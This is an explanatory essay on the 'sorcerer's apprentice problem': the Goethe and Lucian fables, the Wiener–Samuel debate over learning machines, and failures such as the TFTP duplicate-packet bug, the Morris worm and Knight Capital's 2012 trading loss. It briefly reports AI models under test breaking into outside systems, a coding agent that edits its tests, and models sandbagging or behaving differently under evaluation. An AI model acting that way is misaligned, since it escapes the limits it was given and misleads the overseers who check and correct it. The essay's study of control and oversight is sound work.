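# The sorcerer's apprentice problem: building systems whose makers do not understand or control them

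## What is the sorcerer's apprentice problem?

The sorcerer's apprentice problem is the risk that the makers of a system can start it but cannot understand it well enough, or intervene fast enough, to keep it doing what they intended. The name comes from Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's 1797 ballad about a pupil who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the fable to automatic machines in 1960. Programmers, critics of computing and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since used it to make different points. Some mean that the apprentice gave a bad order, and others mean that he did not know how his magic worked or had no way to switch it off. A remedy for one of these faults may not fix the others.

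### The fable

In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling*, the apprentice tells nearly the whole story himself. The old sorcerer has gone out, and the apprentice, who has noted what his master says and does, intends to work wonders too. He orders an old broom to stand on two legs, take a jug and fetch water from the river to fill the bath. The broom does this quickly and well. When every basin is full, he tells it to stop, then realizes he has forgotten the word that turns it back into a broom. He threatens it, then splits it with an axe, and both halves get up and fetch water. As the hall and the steps flood, he cries out for his master. The sorcerer comes home, sends the brooms into the corner with a short command, and adds that only the old master can call them forth as spirits.

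The plot is some sixteen centuries older than the poem. Harland, in *Egyptian wisdom*, places it around the 160s CE, in a satire by the Greek author Lucian of Samosata about educated men who swap tall stories in front of a sceptic. In the 1921 translation of Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, one of these men, Eucrates, tells of travelling through Egypt with a holy man named Pancrates. Pancrates would dress up a broom, a door bar or a pestle and speak a spell over it to make a servant that drew water, bought provisions and cooked. A second spell turned the servant back into an object. Pancrates would not teach the trick, so Eucrates hid in a dark place and overheard the starting spell, which was only three syllables long. He tried it the next day while Pancrates was out. The servant fetched water but kept going until it caused a flood, and when Eucrates split it with an axe, he had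 two water-carriers. Pancrates turned them back into wood and left him for good. When a listener asks whether Eucrates can still do the trick, he answers that he can, but "only half way".

In Goethe's version, the apprentice has forgotten the stopping word, while in the other, Eucrates never heard it. The first is like a team that has lost track of its own software, and the second like one that got a system working by trial and error without ever knowing why it worked.

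Most people today know the story from later adaptations. Paul Dukas based an orchestral piece on Goethe's ballad in 1897, and Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) used Dukas's music and cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice. The film softens the tale. *When the flooding cannot be stopped* (De Backer, 2026) points out that the film has no spoken spells and that the sorcerer removes the water with a gesture, which makes the catastrophe reversible. Goethe's ballad ends with the brooms in their corner and doesn't mention what happens to the water.

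Four parts of the plot also apply to machines. The apprentice starts the broom with a command he took from his master, and it works as well for him as for his master, so he can't judge from his success how much he knows. He has no command to stop the broom, and discovers this only when he needs one. When he tries to fix the problem with an axe, he doubles the flow of water because he is wrong about what keeps the broom going. The rescue comes from someone who understands the magic, so a person with the right knowledge could have stopped the broom all along.

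Writers returned to the fable in 2026, after a summer in which AI models under test had broken into outside computer systems, and the rescue at the end troubled them. In *With AI, we’re all the sorcerer’s apprentice*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Harry McCracken wrote that the happy ending was the one part of the cartoon he could not reconcile with the present, because the companies that made the models had failed to control them too. De Backer argues that the AI companies can still stop their systems but would lose the most by doing so. A co-founder of Anthropic had said that most laboratories can already shut their systems down. De Backer's essay is a polemic, and the ability to shut a system down does not establish that anyone could find the right moment to do it. Still, he distinguishes being able to stop a system from being willing to, which the ballad does not need to do.

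### Understanding and control

Someone understands a system if they can predict what it will do, explain what it did, and change it with the intended effect. They control it if they can steer it, stop it and undo its effects in time for that to matter. The apprentice doesn't understand the broom, since his axe blow does the opposite of what he intended. He also can't control it, because he has forgotten the word that would stop it.

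The definition includes a condition about time because machines are fast. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, observed that people may not understand how a machine performs its task until long after it has finished, when their criticism may be too late to have any effect. Understanding and control also come in degrees and vary from person to person, as when the sorcerer understands and controls the broom that his apprentice cannot stop.

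Either ability can exist without the other, as ordinary life shows:

| | Controlled | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | A bath tap. Its owner knows how much water will come and why, and can shut it off. | A car sliding on ice. The driver knows why it slides and roughly where it will end up, and the brakes do nothing. |
| **Not understood** | Bread dough before the nineteenth century. Bakers sped up the rising with warmth and ended it in the oven, without knowing that yeast is alive. | A rumour. The person who starts it cannot foresee what it will turn into, and cannot call it back. |

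The driver on the ice lacks grip, and learning more physics will not provide it. The bakers had found by trial which methods worked, and these served them very well in the kitchens and with the flours they were used to. But they had no way to reason about unfamiliar cases, such as a dough that would not rise for a reason none of them had met.

The apprentice ends up in the same position as the author of the rumour, though he would not have thought so at first. While the bath is filling, he seems to be in the bakers' position, because the broom does what he wants even though he cannot explain it. The first trips to the river don't show whether he can stop the broom, since he has not yet tried. When a system happens to do what its owner wants, that is little evidence that the owner controls it. The evidence comes from trying to stop or redirect the system, and this should be done while there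 is still time to deal with a failure.

### Delegation and opacity

The problem starts when people delegate a task to a system and stop carrying out or checking each step themselves. Much delegated work now goes to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines delegation to an agent as a transfer of the authority to execute a task, and argues that the user unavoidably hands over discretion too. An instruction such as "fix a piece of code" leaves open what the request means, which actions to take, and what the agent will report at the end. A user who has stopped watching the steps depends heavily on that report. When Mittal and colleagues questioned 73 experienced users about ways agents had departed from their expectations, the failures that participants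 rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Participants were rating scenarios the researchers described, so the results show what users expect to miss, which may differ from what they do miss.

Decades earlier, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had given the general rule that the wider the range of methods we leave to our servants, the more we expose ourselves to accidents (Minsky, 1984). He thought it dangerous to give up "the responsibility of understanding exactly how our wishes will be realized", and named the sorcerer's apprentice among his examples. But limiting a servant's discretion removes most of the benefit of delegation, because a servant who needs every step dictated saves very little work.

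One answer is to base how much we hand over on the nature of the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as more than splitting a job into parts, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and calls for monitoring. Two of the task properties it lists are relevant here. Verifiability (how much difficulty and expense is involved in checking the outcome) bears on understanding, and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects) bears on control. A mathematical proof is easy to check, while checking open-ended research takes skilled labour. A person can throw away a drafted email but cannot take back one that has been sent. Filling a bath is easy to verify, so the apprentice sees at once that he has enough water. If the water had been running into a cellar, he would have noticed later and the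 outcome would have been worse.

The sorcerer's apprentice problem is related to what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which the person who accepts a task has interests of their own and may withhold information from the person who gave it. The apprentice's problem can arise without such a conflict, since a broom has no interests, though a hidden agenda would make it worse. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda either, but they add that in controlled experiments some models have deliberately underperformed on tests or behaved differently under evaluation.

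A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings even with full access to it. Secrecy, by contrast, is a lack of access, as with a letter locked in a drawer. A letter lying open on the table is still opaque to a reader who does not know its language. In the story, the starting spell is secret until Eucrates overhears it. He then has the whole spell, but although it is only three syllables long, he cannot work out from it how to turn a water-carrier back into a pestle. Pancrates can reverse the spell easily, so it is not opaque to everyone, and it is worth asking to whom a system is opaque whenever someone describes it that way.

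### Three causes of the flood

Delegated work can end badly because the order was wrong, because the machine broke, or because nobody could understand or stop what the machine was doing, even though the order was sound and the machine worked. Discussions of the fable often don't distinguish between these causes.

A wrong order is a fault in the specification, the statement of what a system is supposed to do, against which people can test it or prove it correct. The classic case is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his bread, wine and daughter as a result. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write in *AIs as Modern Genies* that Midas got exactly what he asked for, and that his mistake was that he could not list all the restrictions in advance. Their modern example is a coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and might edit the tests.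 The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the mechanism mathematically in a 2014 passage, which appears in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. Suppose a situation has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*. A system that optimises the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because changing them does not count against the objective and may slightly improve the variables that it includes. For example, if the objective covers the water in the bath but not the dryness of the floor, the system can flood the floor and still meet the objective.

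The sorcerer's apprentice problem is different from a mechanical fault, such as a thermostat that sticks and overheats the house although its owner set the right temperature. Nothing in either version of the tale suggests that the broom or the pestle was broken. Schneier and Raghavan note that ordinary software usually fails by freezing or crashing, whereas AI agents increasingly fail by continuing down a path that nobody wanted.

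AI safety researchers make a similar division. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want. The series overview lists this alongside robustness, which means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, and assurance, which means that human operators can easily analyse and understand it. These categories closely match the three causes, but this definition of assurance covers only whether operators can understand a system, not whether they can stop it.

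Most AI writers treat the apprentice's story as one about giving the wrong orders. Russell groups it with the stories of Midas and the genie in the lamp, and CSET repeats the list. Boing Boing's *The (real) hard problem of AI* (2015), reporting on a lecture by Russell, even used "sorcerer's apprentice" to mean the difficulty of posing a problem properly. The old texts only weakly support this reading. Goethe's apprentice says he wants a full bath, and at first he gets one. Lucian's Pancrates sets his pestle to the same chore day after day without harm, and there is no sign that he words his orders more carefully, but he knows the second spell, which stops the pestle. Midas's wish, by contrast, would have ruined anyone who made it. El Comercio's *¿La IA se sale de control?*, a Peruvian commentary of September 2026, calls the broom too obedient. That is true of the first order, but the broom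 also ignores a plain and repeated order to stop.

Still, the reading has some merit. If the apprentice had ordered the broom to carry water until the bath was full and then stand still, the floor would have stayed dry even if he forgot the word to stop it. The flood happened because the order had no end point and he had no other way to end it. Fixing either problem would have been enough. A complete order is easy to write for filling a bath, but Schneier and Raghavan hold that human intentions have never been fully specifiable. If they are right, preventing harm in larger tasks depends heavily on having a way to stop the system and someone who knows when to use it.

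## Does a machine do only what its programmer put into it?

Wiener thought it dangerous to say that nothing can come out of a machine that a person did not put in, though this seems to follow from the fact that people write every instruction in a program. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, he complained that people took the saying to mean that a machine must always stay subject to its makers, who could step in or change its policy whenever they liked. Four months later Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program had supplied Wiener's main evidence, published a refutation in the same journal. The two men agreed about most of what the program had done but disagreed about what it implied.

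The question mattered in practice because factories were adopting computers quickly. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004).

### Wiener's argument from time scales

Wiener started with machines that play games. A simple one scores each legal move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning machine also reviews past games to look for the weights that would have best fitted the wins. Wiener wrote that learning machines could clearly beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He credited them with originality in their tactics and in the weights they arrived at.

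He allowed that people can perhaps, in principle, eventually understand every part of any machine they make. But this might take them longer than the machine takes to do its task, or even generations. It takes longer still when the machine learns, because the programmer writes a procedure that sets the machine's policy instead of setting the policy directly. The designer and operator then lose "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

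The delay matters because people rely on feedback. They do something, see what happens and adjust. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but who cannot stand up because no signals come back about where the limbs are. Wiener thought this could be as great a deprivation as paralysis. An operator who has a working off switch but doesn't know what the machine is about to do is in much the same condition, because stopping the machine in time also requires that knowledge.

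Wiener brought in the fable at this point, with a change to the plot. If the boy had needed to look up the stopping charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. The owner can halt the line on any day, but he may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

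Wiener concluded from this that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the data to intervene before it finishes, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Where people can watch and correct the machine, a badly stated purpose does limited harm, because they can restate it. The faster the damage grows, the less time they have to do so.

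His gravest example meets both conditions. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. The builders would have to train such a machine on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

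Wiener also saw a contradiction in what people want from such machines, and compared it to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help and also wholly obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Wiener wrote that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman owner. The comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a slave, unlike a bottle factory, has wishes of his own. But a master can hardly check a servant's methods in advance if the servant is useful because he finds methods the master would have missed, and the same is true of machines.

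### How the checkers program learned

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes Samuel's program in enough detail to show what he put into it and what he did not. The program ran on an IBM 704 and chose moves by looking ahead. It usually followed each line of play for at least three moves, counting both sides, went further when captures were pending, and never went past 20. It scored the position at the end of each line, then worked backwards, assuming that the machine would pick the move with the highest score and the opponent the one with the lowest. It could not simply head for the position with the highest score, because the opponent would have to cooperate for the machine to get there.

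The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* measures how the two sides compare on one feature, such as mobility (freedom to move), and each *w* is the weight of that feature. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features. The program selected 16 at a time and set their weights and signs. Samuel fixed the piece-advantage term himself, and learning could not alter it.

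Samuel trained the program by having it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights during each game, while Beta kept its weights fixed until the game ended. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. When Alpha had collected enough black marks for losing, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it out of a bad pattern.

No one told the program which weights were wrong, so it compared two of its own estimates. It saved its score for a position, then calculated a new score at its next turn by looking ahead. Samuel called the later score minus the earlier one "delta". The later score was more trustworthy because it took in more of the game. A negative delta suggested that the position had been worse than it looked, and that the features counting against it should have had more weight.

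For each feature the program kept a running figure, *C*, between −1 and 1, which recorded how well the sign of the feature's contribution had matched the sign of delta:

new *C* = old *C* + (*s* − old *C*) / *N*

*s* is 1 if the signs match and −1 if they don't. *N* starts at 16 and rises in steps to 256 as observations of the feature accumulate, so that each new move counts for less.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the program scores a position at +20. The opponent has more freedom to move, so mobility lowered that score. A turn later the look-ahead score is +4, so delta is −16. Mobility's contribution and delta are both negative, so their signs match. If mobility's *C* was 0.30 and *N* is 16, the update raises *C* to 0.30 + 0.70/16, or about 0.344.

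To convert these figures into weights, the program divides the highest *C* by the other feature's *C*, rounds down to a whole number *n*, and makes the leading weight 2ⁿ times the other. Suppose the leading feature has a *C* of 0.66 and was zero in this position, so its *C* doesn't change. Before the update, 0.66/0.30 is 2.2, so *n* is 2 and mobility has a quarter of the leading weight. After this one disappointing turn, 0.66/0.344 is about 1.9, so *n* is 1 and mobility's weight doubles to half the leading weight.

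Samuel's checkers program scored a position by adding up weighted features, a sum anyone can check with a pencil. But about 20 moves in an average game changed the scoring formula, so the first test series of 28 games involved some 560 rounds of changes, and each round affected the moves that led to the next. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later held it again with the opposite sign. Samuel judged the learning surprisingly fast, but "quite erratic and none too stable". By the end of the series, the program was playing like a better-than-average player.

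Samuel said his checkers program could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Wiener gave a more cautious figure of 10 to 20 hours, so he wasn't exaggerating the speed. But Wiener also said in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (U.S. News & World Report, 1964) that the machine had systematically beaten its inventor only "until he learned a little more about checkers". Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that even a greatly improved version could not outplay the masters.

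### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply appeared in Science on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, the machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or follow from those by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

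This argument is better than the slogan because the subsidiary intentions leave room for novelty. Samuel never told his program how much mobility was worth. The program worked that out using a rule he had written, to serve an aim he had chosen. The same answer covers machines that improve their own policies, which Wiener had placed on a higher logical level than machines with a fixed policy. Somebody wrote the procedure for improving the policy, or wrote the program that produced it. However many levels there are, a person wrote the instructions at the top. It follows that a machine cannot take the blame for anything, and that people who say "the computer did it" are hiding somebody's decision.

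The program in the 1959 paper had a built-in term that counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. Samuel noted that if he reversed the sign of that term, the program would play give-away checkers, in which each player tries to lose all their pieces. Learning would only make it better at giving them away, and no amount of practice would bring it back to the ordinary game, because its aim came entirely from Samuel.

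### Causes and foresight

"Nothing comes out that was not put in" can mean that people supplied everything that produced the output, or that they could have predicted the output. The first meaning can be true while the second is false. For example, a program might take a whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232. The rule and the starting number cause all of this, but someone who knows the rule still has to work through the steps to find it out.

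Samuel's own experiments also had faults that he discovered only by running the program, though he had written the instructions that caused them. One version of the program learned by storing positions it had met, with their scores. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so every move led to a stored win and the scores did not favor the move that would finish the game. Several early attempts at learning failed because Samuel had not given the program a proper sense of direction. He fixed this by lowering the score slightly for every move of look-ahead, so that a near win scored higher than a distant one. In other early trials, the program compared scores from before and after a change of weights, and the weights began to oscillate like an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback.

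Wiener drew this distinction explicitly in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). He granted that, in one sense, the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but the designer need not have foreseen all its new habits. Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating his own creation. That is not quite a proof, because a player can know an opponent's habits well and still lose by miscounting. The oscillating weights are better evidence. An essay in *Creative Computing* (1977) likewise called it wrong to conclude that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer, or that the programmer can accurately predict what it will do.

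Even as a statement about causes, the slogan is true only if we read "put in" broadly. Wiener pointed out that a learning machine takes on part of its playing personality from its opponents, so the things "put in" have to include the opponents' moves, which Samuel did not choose.

Samuel's claim that machines have no will doesn't answer Wiener's argument from time scales, because the bottle factory bankrupts its owner without having a will. The claim is stronger against the parts of Wiener's essay about slaves and masters, and about the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to dominate mankind. In those passages Wiener writes as if greater intelligence would itself make machines resist orders, and nothing in the checkers program supports that.

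Samuel's best premise also supports Wiener's argument. If a machine has no intentions except those it derives from its instructions, it has no aim of its own to protect anything the instructions leave out. If the builders of a war machine forgot to include national survival in its definition of victory, the machine would not add it. The trouble would arise because the machine's aim came from its programmers, as Samuel said.

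Wiener also overreached when he wrote that learning machines, by beating their programmers, "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who made them. A programmer can lose a board game to a program and still control it. Samuel's program usually took about 30 seconds over a move and printed its choice, and he could return it to an earlier condition by hand if the learning went wrong. He had lost some of his ability to predict it, but he could still steer it, stop it and undo what it had learned. The program is good evidence that a maker's understanding can fall behind the machine, but Wiener's examples of lost control, the bottle factory and the war machine, were both hypothetical.

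### Second thoughts

By 1964 Wiener had conceded that Samuel could beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice. He had also become more precise about the danger in giving orders. In 1960 he had counted the sorcerer's apprentice among the tales in which magic is literal-minded, and he now explained that people who use such magic get exactly what they ask for, even if they meant something else. A machine that learns to win a war game will pursue victory as the program defines it, even if that means exterminating its own side.

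The larger change was in the remedy. In the 1960 essay, Wiener asked people to be sure of their purpose, which is difficult because they often find out what they want by seeing what they get. In the book, he gave more attention to keeping people involved while the machine works. He observed that we usually compare our progress with what we expected, so the feedback passes through us and we can turn back before it is too late. The risk of catastrophe grows when designers put the feedback inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car that steered itself by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over if he found himself heading for a tree.

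For machine translation, he proposed that an expert human critic teach the machine by correcting it, with the option of choosing among several versions of a sentence before the machine settled on a complete text. He wanted the same for medical diagnosis, and expected that a machine that completed diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. These are good proposals for work that can wait for a person to read it. They help less with the war machine, and even the handle in the car helps only if the driver sees the tree in time.

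Wiener thought that "failsafe" devices were of very little value against a danger that nobody has recognised. A failsafe device makes a breakdown happen in a harmless way, so that a failing pump, for example, empties itself instead of exploding under pressure. He considered such devices legitimate and useful against a danger that the designer understands, but an engineer has to know that a pump can explode before designing it to empty itself.

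Samuel did not change his mind about Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an earlier and more hopeful paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He also noted that Wiener had underestimated computers, whose main use turned out to be information processing, which Wiener had thought beyond them. In another draft of these comments, Samuel (1981) objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings" and endorsed Wiener's older view that the danger in machines came from human stupidity rather than from any will of their own.

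Two decades of useful computers count against Wiener's gloomier passages. They are weaker evidence against his conditional claim, because most of what computers did in those years, such as keeping records, left time to notice a mistake and correct it. Wiener and Samuel largely agreed that people were to blame for these failings. Wiener had written scornfully of "gadget worshipers" who admire machines partly because they can hand them the responsibility for a dangerous decision. He told U.S. News & World Report that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, the result would be suicide and not assassination. Samuel's comments leave open whether the people at fault would discover the problem in time to act.

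## How does a program whose every line is understood get out of hand?

Wiener's examples of machines that escaped their owners' control, the bottle factory and the war machine, were hypothetical, but programmers have since produced real ones. Three are well documented: a file transfer protocol from 1981, a self-copying program from 1988 and a stock trading system from 2012. None of these programs learned from data; people wrote every line. Other people later read the code and explained what had gone wrong. Predicting the failures was much harder, because the harm came largely from how lines interacted in conditions nobody had tried.

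### The file transfer bug

The Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP) is a set of rules for sending a file from one computer to another. It is small enough for simple jobs such as giving a computer the software it needs to start up. *Notes on "TCP/IP Illustrated"* (Davenport, 2004) mentions that the University of Bath used it this way for its library and laboratory machines.

*The TFTP Protocol (Revision 2)* (Sollins, 1981) describes how to send a file over a network. The sender cuts the file into numbered blocks of 512 bytes and sends the first. The receiver acknowledges each block by number, and the sender waits for that acknowledgement before sending the next block. A block shorter than 512 bytes marks the end of the file. Because networks sometimes lose messages, each side runs a timer and may resend its last message if no answer comes in time. Either side may also resend its latest message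 when it receives a duplicate of an old one.

These rules deal well with a lost message. The trouble starts when a message is only late, as in this example, where the network delays the acknowledgement of block 10:

| | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends block 10. | Acknowledges 10, but the network delays the message. |
| 2 | Stops waiting and sends block 10 again. | Acknowledges 10 again. |
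| 3 | Gets the late acknowledgement of 10 and sends block 11. | Acknowledges 11. |
| 4 | Gets the second acknowledgement of 10 and sends block 11 again. | Acknowledges 11 again. |
| 5 | Gets the first acknowledgement of 11 and sends block 12. | Acknowledges 12. |
| 6 | Gets the second acknowledgement of 11 and sends block 12 again. | Acknowledges 12 again. |

Every later block is sent twice, although after the second row no timer runs out and the network delivers everything promptly. Two acknowledgements produce two blocks, which produce two more acknowledgements. Davenport works through a case where a block, not an acknowledgement, is late. The two computers end up in the same loop.

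Internet engineers officially named this bug "Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome" in RFC 1123, a 1989 standard whose passage on it is reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome*. If the transfer finishes, the file still arrives intact, because the blocks are numbered and the receiver can ignore a second block 11. But a file of a million bytes takes 1,954 blocks, so one late message near the start adds almost 2,000 unneeded blocks and as many unneeded acknowledgements. Messages are often late because the network is congested, and the duplicates congest it further, which makes more messages late. Each time a timer expires too early, it can add another copy. A lost message helps, because it removes one of the duplicates and only the other continues.

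RFC 1123 fixes this by forbidding the sender to resend its current block in response to a duplicate acknowledgement. In the fourth row of the table, the sender would ignore the second acknowledgement of block 10 and send block 11 only once. The sender keeps its timer in case a block is lost. Sollins (1992) reissued the rules in *The TFTP Protocol (Revision 2)*, making the correction in only a few words. The 1981 text counted each new block as a reply to the acknowledgement of the previous block. The 1992 text counts it as a reply to the first such acknowledgement and requires no reply to duplicates. Sollins credits the revision to Noel Chiappa, who originally designed the protocol.

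Programs already in use did not change when the standard did. In April 2011, Garrod told the mailing list of curl, a widely used file-transfer library, that as far as he could see its latest version still had the bug (*Re: potential TFTP bug*, 2011). He was puzzled that it had lasted so long when RFC 1123 warned about it explicitly. He also objected to the simple fix, which was to stop responding to repeated acknowledgements. The faulty rule had been making up for a slow timer. By default, curl waited 15 seconds before resending a block and restarted the timer whenever an acknowledgement arrived, so with the fix every lost block would hold up the transfer for more than 15 seconds. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, asked for a short explanation of the problem. He guessed that the bug had survived because it "hasn't harmed or annoyed enough people", and he had not seen a patch for it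 (Stenberg, 2011).

The bug resembles the moment in the ballad when the apprentice's axe turns one broom into two, but it is much less serious than the flood. Although the designers had lost some of their ability to predict the system, the copying ended with the file, and a user who noticed it could cancel the transfer. The fault was in the specification, so a program could have the bug because it followed the rules.

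### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other machines. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989). The worm could infect only Sun and VAX machines, but it reached thousands of them. It got in by exploiting flaws in common mail and user-lookup programs, guessing passwords, and logging in from machines that others were set up to trust.

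Morris meant to break in but does not seem to have meant to do damage. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, studied three reconstructions of the code and judged the worm benign in intent, provided that only one version of it existed. It sent no information from the machines it infected and wrote to their disks only to copy itself. But as copies piled up, they used up the machines' capacity and slowed them down. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, reports that some machines failed completely when they ran out of memory or room for new processes. The overload didn't serve the worm's purpose either, because it made people notice the worm.

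The copies piled up although Morris had written code to prevent it. Each copy kept its own list of the machines it had infected and could not see the others' lists, so several copies would reach the same machine. To thin them out, a new arrival looked for another copy on the machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to pick a loser, which marked itself to quit. But a defender could have exploited this by running a fake copy that told real ones to quit. Spafford thinks this is probably why one worm in seven skipped the check. These worms, which he calls immortal, never took part in the thinning again.

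Giving each copy a one-in-seven chance of becoming immortal slowed the accumulation of worms but did not stop it. Even if the check always worked, about a seventh of the copies reaching a machine would become immortal, and the others would eliminate one another until roughly one remained. Only shutting down the machine would clear the immortal copies. Morris expected that to happen every week or two, so his design would have worked if copies had arrived slowly enough. Suppose a machine was shut down every ten days. With one arrival a day, it would gather only one or two immortal worms between shutdowns, but with one arrival every ten minutes, it would have about 200 by the tenth day. The safe value of the probability therefore depended on how often copies arrived, which Morris had to guess. The arrival rate also rose as the worm spread, because every copy looked for more machines.

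The worm's check for other copies had faults besides the one-in-seven choice, which accounts often blame alone. Eichin and Rochlis found that if several worms reached a clean machine within roughly 5 to 20 seconds of each other, all of them looked for an established worm, found none and tried to take that role. One succeeded, and the rest gave up and could no longer receive an instruction to quit. A slow machine could also make the exchange of numbers between worms time out, with the same result. Extra worms slowed the machine, which let more worms escape the check. Even a worm selected to quit did not do so until it had gathered its lists of targets and tried many passwords. Spafford found a further fault in the main loop, which could make every worm infect another machine on the local network each time through, and he thought this could lead to exponential growth there. A smaller probability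 would have helped, but it would not have fixed any of these other faults.

Morris had written no command to recall the worm's copies, so the people whose machines they had reached had to stop them. At the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), staff first thought the worm was a local program running out of control. They killed its processes, saw everything return to normal and went out for dinner before they worked out what it was. MIT's Statistics Center cleaned its machines repeatedly, but they kept reinfecting one another.

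Many sites shut off their electronic mail because the worm could get in through the mail program. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm had other routes in, and the people who knew how to stop it were sending instructions by mail. Berkeley programmers had posted the first fixes by about six on Thursday morning, roughly 13 hours after the release, but the mail shutdowns slowed the spread of those fixes. An even earlier warning did almost no good. At 3:34 that morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard anonymously posted three steps for stopping the worm, including a detail about the user-lookup program that only the worm's originator could have known at that point. Eichin and Rochlis say a mail relay held the message for 20 hours, but the time stamps they print put the delay at nearly two days. The message reached MIT on Saturday morning.

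Some of the measures that worked were simple. Administrators could protect a machine by disconnecting it from the network, though its users then lost network access. They could also create a folder with the name the worm used for its own program file, which stopped the worm from spreading to that machine. They had to know a good deal about the worm to choose that name, and they had time to learn it because the outbreak lasted days. Later worms spread too fast for this. Rohloff and Basar cite measurements of the Slammer worm of 2003, which infected more than 90 per cent of some 75,000 vulnerable computers in under ten minutes.

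### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest stockbroking firms in the United States, and its trades made up about ten per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, describes what went wrong at the firm on 1 August 2012. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC found that the fault was in Knight's order router, a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, for example, the router could send out a series of smaller orders until it had bought them all.

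The router contained an old function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded for each customer order and stopped the function when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier part of the program, where Power Peg no longer received its result, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. This did no harm for seven years, because nothing switched Power Peg on.

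In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag (a marker in an order) that had once turned it on. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician copied the new code to seven but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending out orders after the customers' orders had been filled, because the part of Knight's system that recorded completed orders did not notify the router. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. This left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of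 shares it had sold without owning them. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

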